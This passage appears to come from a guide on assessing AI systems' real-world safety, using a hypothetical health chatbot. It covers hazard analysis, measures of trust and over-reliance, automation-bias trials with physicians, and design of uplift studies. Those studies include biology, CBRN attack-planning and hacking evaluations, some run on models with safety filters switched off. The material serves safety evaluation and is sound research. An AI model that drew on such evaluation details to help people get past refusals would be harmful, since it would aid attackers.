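| Change after the chat | The advice is right at six o'clock, but the visitor gets worse at ten and doesn't ask again | What happened over the following hours |

Measuring only reliance would misdiagnose some interaction failures. A user who mistakes a chatbot's correct medical advice for reassurance, and so doesn't act on it, would be counted as under-relying. But more trust in the chatbot would not help, because the user thinks they are following its advice. They need clearer wording. Similarly, a user who omits a symptom may end up over-relying on bad advice, and the remedy may be a better question instead of a warning.

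Analysts also look for cases where a good decision isn't carried out. For example, a visitor may decide to call an ambulance but dial a wrong number that the chatbot supplied. Thomas's later *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (2024) revises how he teaches this step.

### Mapping human and machine activity side by side

Larwood and colleagues published a different method in December 2025, for teams in which a person and an AI system each make decisions. It builds on earlier work that describes both as repeating a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The method has five steps:

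1. Draw the person's activities and the machine's activities in parallel columns.
2. Mark each point of contact, where something one of them does becomes something the other observes.
3. Apply a general list of failure types at each point.
4. Reword each failure to fit the particular system.
5. Trace its causes back through the diagram and its effects forward.

The example is an imaginary AI system that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. It was inspired by a December 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. The analysis found that when the controller reads the recommendation, the order might keep changing, make no sense or take too long to understand. If it makes no sense, one controller might learn to ignore the system, while another might accept its recommendations without understanding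 them. The analysis traced this failure back to unfamiliar data and to a system that reacts too strongly to small changes.

The list of failure types covers the four kinds of human intention, from use to disuse, and six questions about the machine's behaviour. Here are the six questions with examples for the chatbot.

| Failure type | Question | Example for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | It misses one urgent case in 20 |
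| Bias | Do the bad outputs follow a pattern? | It misses more urgent cases described in non-standard English |
| Variability | Does the same input get the same output? | A visitor asks three times and keeps the answer they like |
| Stability | Does a small change in input change the output greatly? | One extra word turns "rest" into "go to hospital" |
| Uncertainty | Does the system take account of confidence and report it? | It sounds equally sure about a cold and a rare disease |
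| Robustness | Does it cope near the limits of its design? | It answers a question about a newborn as if about an adult |

The five failures from STPA do not include the visitor who asks three times. An analyst could have found that case through STPA, but only by thinking to ask about it, whereas the list prompts the question at every point of contact between person and machine. However, because the method starts from these contacts, it is less likely to lead an analyst to the visitor who gets worse at ten o'clock, when there is no contact. Larwood and colleagues say their lists are not exhaustive and intend the method to supplement established ones. They illustrate it with the imaginary landing system but do not test whether analysts who use it find more failures.

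### What these methods add to a component-by-component analysis

The usual alternative is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which an analyst lists the system's parts, asks how each could fail and what would follow, and scores the results. An FMEA of the chatbot's software would include a wrong answer and a crashed server. It would probably omit advice that a user reads as reassurance, because no part has failed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI in general, that a system can operate exactly as its training shaped it and still lead to a hazard. Side-by-side mapping adds the human response. For example, the same confusing output can cause disuse in one person and misuse in another. FMEA can also cover human actions, as when hospitals apply it to steps that staff carry out.

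Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison so far, STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at much lower cost. Independent evidence is less favourable. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a car's collision-avoidance system. Of the 30 distinct hazards they counted, both methods found 13, STPA alone found nine and FMEA alone found eight. A different person did each analysis, so the differences may come from the analysts rather than the methods. Neither analysis found a hazard involving human error, perhaps because the system needs little from the driver.

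In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had three groups of seven students analyse three systems using STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to the combinations of failures behind it. They pooled the software safety requirements that the three techniques uncovered and measured the share each technique had found.

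| Technique | Average share of requirements found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 88 minutes |

STPA did best but took longest, contrary to the claim that it has a lower cost. Experienced analysts might be quicker. It still found less than half of the pooled list, which is a good reason to use more than one method. Neither comparison involved a chatbot or looked for failures in how members of the public use a product. The case for using STPA in those settings rests mainly on the fact that it includes the user in the analysis, not on measured results.

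### How far to trust the list

The list depends on who draws it up. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a study in which separate groups applied FMEA to the same process and reached different conclusions about what could fail and how serious it would be. People also disagree when they score the same list. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre scored 34 possible failures from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. For 17 of them, scores on at least one scale differed by more than five points. The staff then met, agreed on scores, removed two failures from the list and added four.

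No one can show that a list is complete, either. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe action provably complete, but an analyst must still think of the right actions and circumstances. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked two English hospital teams' analyses of the use of two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' records, 13 were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had included.

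Two teams working separately can get a rough idea of how much they have missed. Suppose one team lists 20 failures for the chatbot and another lists 15, with ten in common. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so its 15 may be about half of the total:

$$\frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

Together the teams have listed 25 failures, so about five remain unfound. The calculation assumes that the teams worked independently and that all failures are equally easy to find. Some failures, like the omitted doses, are hard for everyone to think of, so the true number is usually higher.

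These methods also do not measure how often a failure happens. In STPA, analysts consider the worst case and deliberately ignore how likely it is. Leveson and Thomas argue that the assumptions behind failure probabilities do not hold for software or people. Even if nobody can predict one visitor's decision, an assessor can still measure what share of visitors ignore correct advice. A later section uses that share in a risk model. Analysts' guesses are a poor substitute for this measurement. In the antibiotic study, the teams' frequency scores had little relation to the number of incident reports. However, hospital reporting systems miss most incidents, so the reports are not a reliable standard either.

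### Choosing what to study

Six user groups and five interaction failures give the health service 30 combinations, but it may have enough money to study only three. It also has little time. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a hospital trial in which staff proposed 19 topics in six months and completed eight. They dropped seven others because the participants had no time. Staff chose seven of the eight completed topics because a process was new or had recently changed, and one because of a reported adverse event.

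FMEA sets priorities by multiplying the scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Shebl and colleagues reject this formula because the scores only put failures in order, so an 8 is not twice as bad as a 4. With a detection score of 8, a failure scored 3 for severity and 8 for frequency gets 192, and so does one scored 8 for severity and 3 for frequency. Kaplan and Garrick saw a similar problem in multiplying probability by consequence.

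STPA links every failure to a loss, so an assessor can start with the failures that lead to the worst loss. Of these, the best to study are those with the least existing evidence and where a result could change the decision to launch. For the chatbot, this favours studying omitted symptoms and advice read as reassurance among people who can't easily see a doctor. Unnecessary hospital trips matter less and may show up in the emergency department's records.

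Handovers from one party to another also deserve early attention. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, found that unsafe actions by the remote operators of autonomous ships were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. Health websites are very different from ships, but the chatbot makes a similar handover when it sends a visitor to the phone line. An assessor could test with little effort whether the visitor calls and whether the nurse sees what the visitor typed.

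Some of the budget should go to studying ordinary visitors who were not selected with a particular failure in mind. Asking them open questions about what they understood and did may reveal failures missing from the list. The assessor should also record which groups and failures the studies left out, so that whoever decides on the launch does not mistake an untested risk for a low one.

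## Measuring trust and reliance

After deciding which failures to study, an assessor needs to know how often people act on the system's answers and how often those answers are wrong. Asking people whether they trust the system is quicker than recording what they do with it, but their ratings often don't match their behaviour.

### How far trust and reliance come apart

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, recorded both trust and reliance. Undergraduates answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, a language model OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In each of the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer with one group and the wrong answer with another. The fifth conversation was about a question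 the participant had felt unsure of, and the model disagreed with every participant.

In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. Those whose assistant had been wrong four times rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet 61% of them had just adopted its answer in the fifth conversation. In the second experiment, participants did not learn the right answers. They still rated the always-wrong assistant as being wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 out of 7 against 3.0), but they adopted its final answer almost as often (89% against 90%).

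Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI because it invented facts and was weak at mathematics. They still relied on it heavily, largely because social barriers made human experts harder to approach. Workload, self-confidence and the risks of a task also affect reliance, according to *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022). *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a person's general tendency to trust did not predict their reliance on AI.

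Trust ratings can still help explain behaviour. For example, they can help tell whether visitors ignore the health chatbot's correct advice because they doubt it or because they misread it.

### Trust questionnaires

The trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most often was written in 2000 by Jian, Bisantz and Drury for automated systems in general. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 to 7, some favourable (e.g. the system is dependable) and others unfavourable (e.g. the system is deceptive). Researchers often reverse the scores on the unfavourable statements and average all 12 into a single trust score.

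Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this questionnaire on 1,485 people who had watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The answers fitted two scales, one for trust and one for distrust, rather than a single scale, so a person can score high on both. For example, one visitor might give the health chatbot 6 for every statement, favourable or unfavourable, because it is usually right but could do serious harm. Another might have no opinion and answer 4 throughout. Reversing the scores for unfavourable statements turns the first visitor's 6s on those statements into 2s. If the questionnaire had equal numbers of each kind of statement, both visitors would then average 4. Reporting trust and distrust separately would show the difference between them.

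Hoffman and colleagues later wrote a shorter questionnaire for explainable AI, and De Duro and colleagues published the Trust-In-LLMs Index for language models in 2025. Many experiments use only one or two questions of their own, which makes their results hard to compare.

The main limitation of trust ratings would remain even if the questions were better worded. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes trust as a broad impression of a system, whereas people decide case by case whether to rely on it. A visitor may rate the chatbot highly because of its good advice about colds, then follow its bad advice about chest pain. The rating also doesn't show whether that trust is warranted, so an assessor should not treat a rise in trust as an improvement in safety.

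### Counting right and wrong acceptances

To measure reliance, the assessor needs to know whether each AI answer was right and whether the person accepted it. Together, these give four possible results, and each letter stands for the number of cases with that result.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | *a*: correct acceptance | *b*: under-reliance |
| **AI wrong** | *c*: over-reliance | *d*: correct rejection |

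A person can over-rely only when the AI is wrong, so the over-reliance rate is a share of the wrong answers. In the same way, the under-reliance rate is a share of the right ones:

$$\text{over-reliance rate} = \frac{c}{c+d} \qquad \text{under-reliance rate} = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. One group of users accepts its answers selectively, and another accepts all of them. Because there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one.

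| | Selective group | Group that accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Under-reliance rate | 8/80 = 10% | 0% |
| Over-reliance rate | 12/20 = 60% | 100% |
| Final accuracy | 72 + 8 = 80% | 80 + 0 = 80% |

The selective group catches eight of the system's 20 errors and the other group catches none, but an assessor who looked only at accuracy would think the groups were equally safe. If a product's safety case depends on users noticing its mistakes, assessors need the over-reliance rate to test that claim.

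The difference also matters when the system changes. If *p* is the share of AI answers that are right, *U* the under-reliance rate and *O* the over-reliance rate, then for yes-or-no questions

$$\text{final accuracy} = p(1-U) + (1-p)(1-O)$$

If an update reduced the system's accuracy to 60% and users kept their habits, the selective group would score 70% and the group that accepts everything would score 60%. If the system improved to 95%, the selective group would score 87.5% and the other group 95%. Accepting everything therefore works well with a very accurate system, but it gives no protection if the system gets worse.

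The assessor also needs to know what the advice was. Suppose all 20 wrong answers tell people with an emergency to stay at home. The group that accepts every answer misses 20 emergencies, and the selective group misses 12. If the eight right answers that the selective group rejects are advice to stay at home, eight healthy people make a wasted trip. If they are advice to call an ambulance, the selective group misses eight more emergencies, so both groups miss 20. Separate tables for "stay at home" and "get help now" would let the assessor tell these cases apart.

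### Comparing answers before and after advice

A table of acceptances does not show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. Someone who already believed a wrong answer counts in the table as over-relying on an AI that agreed with them. Psychologists who study advice therefore ask people for an answer, give them the advice, and then ask for a final answer. The simplest measure is the switching rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer.

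For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a doctor estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are cancerous, the AI estimates 60% and the doctor settles on 30%, the doctor has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A value of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026).

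They also note that the measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It can also fall below 0 or above 1, and researchers often round such values to 0 or 1, which hides strong reactions. One alternative divides the size of the person's change by that change plus their remaining distance from the advice. This always gives a result between 0 and 1 but ignores the direction of the change. If the doctor above moved from 20% down to 10%, away from the advice, the original measure would give −0.25, while the alternative would give 0.17, as if the doctor had partly followed the advice.

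Neither the switching rate nor the weight of advice takes account of who was right. Two other scores do, and each uses only the cases in which the person's choice could change the result:

- **Rightly following the AI**: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which they switched to the AI's answer.
- **Rightly keeping one's own view**: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which they kept their answer.

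Researchers call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Ideally both are 100%. Someone who always follows the AI gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answer and cited sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their answer. They rightly followed CORA in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%). When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%) and gave it up in the other 17. Their overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

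Those 17 lost answers are 35% of the 48 cases but only 2% of all 736 decisions. Published studies use both kinds of percentage, so an assessor should check the denominator before comparing "automation bias rates" between studies. The smaller figure depends on how often the AI was wrong in the study, so it does not apply to a system with a different error rate.

Asking participants for a first answer can change their behaviour, because it makes them think before they see the AI's advice. Visitors to a health chatbot may have no view of their own until they read its reply, so a study that asks for one beforehand could underestimate their over-reliance. One solution is to ask only half the participants for a first answer and compare the two halves' final choices.

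Researchers can also look for signs of over-reliance in what people do on screen. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who used a language model containing planted misinformation to answer quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. People who over-relied on the model were more likely to skip reading the task first and to copy whole paragraphs from the model. These signs can help researchers decide where to look, but copying alone doesn't show over-reliance, because people also copy paragraphs that are correct.

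### Experiments on automation bias with language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

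Physicians given the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted difference in how often physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right was 18.3 points.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because both groups received sound advice on three of the cases. If the two groups did equally well on those, the loss in reasoning score on the other three was about 28 points. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so some did not look at the advice at all.

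In the trial, training and a free choice about whether to consult the AI did not prevent automation bias among physicians. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than with none. Errors were planted in half the cases, and that rate is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT is wrong.

Doctors' experience can affect how much they gain from AI advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased output removed much of the benefit.

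Earlier systems that were not language models caused even larger losses. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists were correct 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A later section considers how to measure such differences between individuals.

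### What makes people rely more or less

**Stated confidence.** *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses a game to measure how people respond to a model's expressions of confidence. A player sees a question and the start of an AI reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer. They can rely on the hidden answer or say they will look it up later. Relying on a right answer earns points, relying on a wrong one loses them, and looking it up scores nothing. The phrases came from nine language models in public use, and each of the three experiments had 50 participants. The table shows how often players relied on the AI in two of the five subject areas in one experiment.

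| Confidence of the phrase | College mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|
| High, such as "I'm certain it's..." | 90.1% | 83.3% |
| Moderate, such as "I believe it's..." | 58.5% | 49.6% |
| Low, such as "It could be..." | 14.6% | 7.3% |

Wording changed reliance by about 75 percentage points, while the subject changed it by seven to nine. Players relied on moderate phrases about five points more often when the AI usually sounded unsure than when it usually sounded certain. Adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" made the AI seem much warmer but raised reliance by less than two points on average.

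Players never saw the answers, so the game isolates the effect of the wording but cannot measure how well people spot a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their own models' phrases this way before release. These tests still require human players, since *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) found that simulated users did not reproduce the human rates.

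*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites an experiment in which first-person expressions of uncertainty reduced reliance on complete answers too. Lower reliance makes people safer only if the model expresses uncertainty mainly when its answers are wrong. If it hedges every answer, people may reject correct answers along with wrong ones.

Explainability is only weakly correlated with trust. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) pooled many studies and found a correlation of 0.194, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. The effect of explanations on reliance varies with the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw the model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of its right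 answers and reached the right answer in 47.5% of the cases where it was wrong. Their final accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the model's answers.

Readers can check the reasoning in an admission test question because everything they need is on the page, but a medical image is harder to check. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem.

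Cited sources can help or harm readers, depending on whether they seem to support the answer. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their view in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that none of its sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if a source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, so harder questions could explain part of the difference. Still, assessors should check how people respond to misleading citations before counting citations as a safeguard.

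**Past errors.** People adjust to a system's mistakes if they find out about them. Jones and colleagues' third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to either see the right answer after each question or get no feedback. The researchers then tested whether the AI could talk students out of a right answer they had been very confident about. Among students who conversed with the AI and received feedback, the previously helpful assistant succeeded 67% of the time and the previously unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

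Students' reliance on the assistant was high from the first conversation and fell only when they saw evidence of errors. This is a concern for the health chatbot, whose visitors seldom see such evidence. But the experiment covered only a few short conversations, and the researchers had instructed the model to be persuasive, so reliance may develop differently over months of ordinary use.

Rosbach and colleagues tested how time pressure affects reliance on AI. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with help from an image-analysis system. Each time, the experts worked under time pressure on half the images. In about 7% of all AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been on the correct side of a clinical threshold moved to the wrong side after a wrong AI prediction. Time pressure did not make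 this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger and increased the AI's influence on the final estimates. Results from other studies are mixed, and some found that people rely less on automation when time is short.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, review studies in which people were more willing to use AI when errors had serious consequences, and others in which they checked it more closely or preferred their own judgement. One reason for the mixed results may be that high stakes make people want both help and certainty. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people over-rely on AI less when they have more to gain from checking it. A study that pays participants the same whatever they answer could therefore overestimate over-reliance, though patients who are frightened and in a hurry might check even less than participants do.

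### Warnings and forced checks

The standard warning under a chatbot's reply seems to have little effect. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read an argument for the other that the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. Half also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

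The result does not rule out a useful effect. The confidence interval for the odds ratio of changing, with the warning versus without it, runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have more than halved the odds or more than doubled them. The students also rarely followed the AI, which left little room for a reduction. Because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, the trial could not test whether a warning helps people reject wrong advice while still accepting correct advice.

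Other experiments support the same conclusion, however. Jones and colleagues told all their participants that the advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically. Without feedback, 89% of those with the always-wrong assistant still adopted its final answer.

There is better evidence for warnings about a particular answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to diagnose six cases with or without extra information about ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. The extra information was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The researchers derived the rating by averaging the output of three language models from different families. Physicians who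 saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the two cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. The lights probably helped by directing physicians' attention to the doubtful cases, which a general warning cannot do. That would work only if the rating models did not share ChatGPT's mistakes. An error they all made would get a green light and might become harder to catch.

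Designers can also force people to think before they accept an answer, for instance by making them wait or decide for themselves first. *Is That Clear?* cites studies in which such steps reduced over-reliance, but users rated them less favourably. A developer who chooses between designs by user satisfaction might therefore reject the safer one.

A forced check can also direct attention to the wrong thing. Chanda and colleagues made every physician judge whether each source supported CORA's answer before making a final decision. Physicians still gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support a wrong one. The study had no comparison group without this step, so the step may still have prevented some errors.

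A more specific check for the health chatbot would show visitors a short list of danger signs and ask whether they have any before they read "you can stay at home". To test it, the assessor would compare over-reliance and under-reliance rates with and without the list. If the list frightens visitors with colds into going to hospital, the under-reliance rate will rise.

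## Running controlled studies with human participants

An assessor can run a human uplift study, with a comparison group that works without the AI system, to find out how people would have managed without it. An assessor cannot learn this from a record of which AI answers people accept.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public study of this kind in a working laboratory, conducted in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Language models already outperformed experts on written biology tests, and the researchers, most of them from an organisation called Active Site, wanted to know whether the models would also help beginners do laboratory work. They gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were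 harmless, and nobody carried out the tasks as one continuous project. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The implications for safety depend on the trial's design.

### The question and the comparison group

A useful research question specifies the people, the system, the task and the alternative to the system. Hong and colleagues asked whether novices with access to the leading models of mid-2025 and the internet were more likely to complete the core tasks than novices with the internet alone. Because they asked about access, they counted everyone in the AI group, including people who barely used the models. This suits a decision about releasing a model, since a developer can control who has access but not how much they use it. Comparing heavy users with light users could give a misleading estimate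 of AI's effect, because the heavy users may be more motivated.

The question also determines which version of the system to test. The Active Site trial used models with their safety filters switched off, so it measured the help available to someone who gets round the filters. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested models that could refuse. RAND, a research institute, ran that trial for the UK's AI Security Institute. In it, 157 people attempted hacking exercises, and half of those with AI had a model refuse a request. A test with refusals is closer to the product the public gets, but the result may not hold for attackers who are better at evading refusals.

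The choice of comparison group changes what the study measures.

| What the comparison group has | What the study measures | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| The internet, with AI blocked | The whole effect of AI | Questions about new dangers |
| Whatever people use now | The effect of adding this product | A decision to launch |
| Help from a human expert | Whether AI can stand in for the expert | Services where AI might replace staff |
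| An older AI model | The gain from one model to the next | Work that few people still do without AI |

Hong and colleagues blocked AI, including the AI summaries in search results. For the hypothetical health chatbot, the natural comparison is the health service's symptom pages and phone line, which visitors use now. Comparing the chatbot with no information would overstate its benefit.

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 16 people who run uplift studies. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion before AI assistants, so the measured benefit of an assistant depends on which earlier tools the comparison group keeps.

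### Recruitment and training

Researchers cannot recruit bioterrorists, so they study people with similar skills. Hong and colleagues accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory work. Most (81%) were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. Students may be as skilled as a malicious novice, but they differ in motive and in how long they would persist.

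*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon that measured whether a model that was not yet public helped people plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. In most of these areas, participants needed at least one college course in a relevant science but could not have finished a degree in it. The researchers invited over 7,000 people to end up with 527. Requiring some training keeps out people who would fail with or without the model's help, but the result then applies only to the narrower group.

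A study with enough participants can compare how much AI access helps people at different skill levels. On the easiest exercise in the RAND trial, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that novices gain more.

How participants are paid affects how hard they try. Hong and colleagues paid them by the hour, plus a bonus for completing the study. A bonus for success would better match a real attacker's motivation, but it would also give the comparison group a reason to cheat by using AI.

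Hong and colleagues gave all participants a four-hour course in using AI before assigning them to groups. If they had trained only the AI group, the result would have mixed the effects of the tool and the course. How much training to give depends on the question. Untrained participants show what ordinary users get from a system now, while well-trained ones show what a determined person could get from it. Four hours may have been too little for the second purpose, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. However, the researchers found no sign that heavier AI users did better on the one task with enough successes to check.

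The health chatbot's users will have had no training, so participants in its trial should have none either. The assessor should recruit people who come to the health service's website or phone line with a symptom, because paid volunteers may be more used to chatbots. The sample should include people who can't easily see a doctor, because the earlier analysis found the most serious failures in this group.

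### Random assignment

If people chose whether to use AI, the more motivated ones might choose it and then succeed because of their motivation. Random assignment prevents this by making the groups alike on average, even in unmeasured ways. An independent statistician assigned participants in the Active Site study using a program that drew on a public source of random numbers. The researchers registered in advance which numbers the program would use, so nobody could repeat the draw until they liked the result. The two groups worked in separate rooms on laptops supplied by the study.

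In the simplest design, each participant works either with or without AI for the whole study. This requires many participants, because differences in ability between people can hide the effect of AI. Having each participant work both with and without AI removes much of this problem, because each person's results can be compared across the two conditions. But participants may carry over what they learned in one condition to the other, or improve with practice.

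Gupta and colleagues combined the two designs. One group wrote an attack plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. A second group only wrote a plan without the model, and a third had the model from the start. Comparing first-day plans across the groups showed how much the model helped people starting from scratch. Comparing the first group's two plans was meant to show how much it helped with revision. However, no group revised its plan without the model, so part of any improvement could have come from the extra day's work.

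Researchers can also assign tasks instead of people to be done with or without AI, as in the experiments with software developers described below. When people work closely together, it may be better to assign whole classes or teams, so that people with AI don't pass on what they learn to the comparison group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury et al., 2026) includes this among its precautions. Assigning whole groups makes the results less precise, because 20 people in one class provide less information than 20 people in 20 classes.

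### Outcomes, blinded scoring and the analysis plan

A study with many outcomes will probably find a difference in one of them by luck. If AI has no effect and the researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

or 64%. Researchers therefore name one primary outcome in advance. Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks. That was close to the danger they cared about, but it was hard to achieve. They also recorded success on each task and set a milestone partway through it.

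Instruments measured most of the results, which left little room for opinion. To keep the scorers from knowing who had used AI, the researchers had participants submit samples under code names, and two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before handing them over. After the study had ended, the researchers decided that one pass mark was unrealistically high and lowered it. They did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

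Some outcomes depend on judgement. In the Amazon study, experts rated each plan without knowing whether the person who wrote it had access to the model. Each plan received four to six ratings, and an extra expert joined when the scores were far apart. Nobody could ethically carry out the plans, so the ratings measure how convincing a plan looks to an expert, not whether it would work. In a trial of the health chatbot, doctors could judge what care visitors had needed from their later medical records, without knowing who had used the chatbot.

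Hong and colleagues registered their design before the trial and a detailed analysis plan before learning who was in which group. Between the two registrations, they switched to a statistical test suited to small numbers because so few people had succeeded. Researchers can still make such changes after registering a plan, but registration lets readers see them.

The plan should also state how large an effect must be to matter. Gupta and colleagues decided in advance to count a model's help as material only if the difference was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the rating scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this rule. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and when retested, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

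The rule makes false alarms unlikely, but it could miss a real danger, which may be the worse mistake in a safety assessment. For example, a model that helped greatly with new plans but not at all with revisions would pass.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

The Active Site researchers found no significant difference in completion of the core tasks. The people with AI were slightly less likely to finish, as the ratio of the two rates shows:

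$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} = 0.79$$

The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI access cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If four more people with AI had finished, the ratio would have been 1.58, and the headline result might have been that AI raised the completion rate by more than half.

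Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes. From pilot work, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters also guessed too high, at 12% and 27%. Given the internet group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%.

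The RAND hacking trial had the same problem. Hardly anyone completed its harder exercises, with or without AI, so those exercises provided little evidence about AI's effect.

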